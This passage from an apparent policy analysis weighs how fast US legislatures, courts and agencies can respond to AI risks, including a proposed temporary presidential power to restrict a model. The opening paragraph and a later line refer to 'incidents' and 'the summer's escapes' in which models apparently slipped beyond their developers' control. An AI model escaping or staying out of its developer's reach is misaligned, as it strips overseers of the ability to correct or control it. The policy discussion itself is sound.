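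These incidents make it hard to dismiss loss of control as a distant possibility, but they do not show how soon a model could escape and stay beyond its developer's reach. If that could happen within months, a stretched power may be the only one available in the US. If it is several years away, it would be a serious mistake for an agency to stretch a power now and lose it in court before it is needed.

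The sides also disagree about whether the danger starts with developers or users. GovAI and Amodei both emphasise what happens inside the developer, and the summer's escapes support their view. Bank supervisors, by contrast, were alarmed by Mythos mainly because of what attackers might do with it. Since both kinds of danger exist, Engler's approach and Amodei's could be combined, with sector agencies controlling how their industries use AI and a frontier regulator dealing with training and internal use.

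Legislatures may not be able to keep pace with AI. AI legislation in Congress has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January and their leaders support a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September called on developers to negotiate a slowdown that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. The letter presented this as a supplement to government action.

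Courts can be too slow as well, since the June order ended before any judge had publicly ruled on it.

The Center for American Progress argues that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model quickly. To check that power, the center proposes that every restriction come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a power would remove much of the legal doubt about an emergency order. But it would need a firm time limit, because an administration could otherwise keep renewing a restriction while lawsuits continued.
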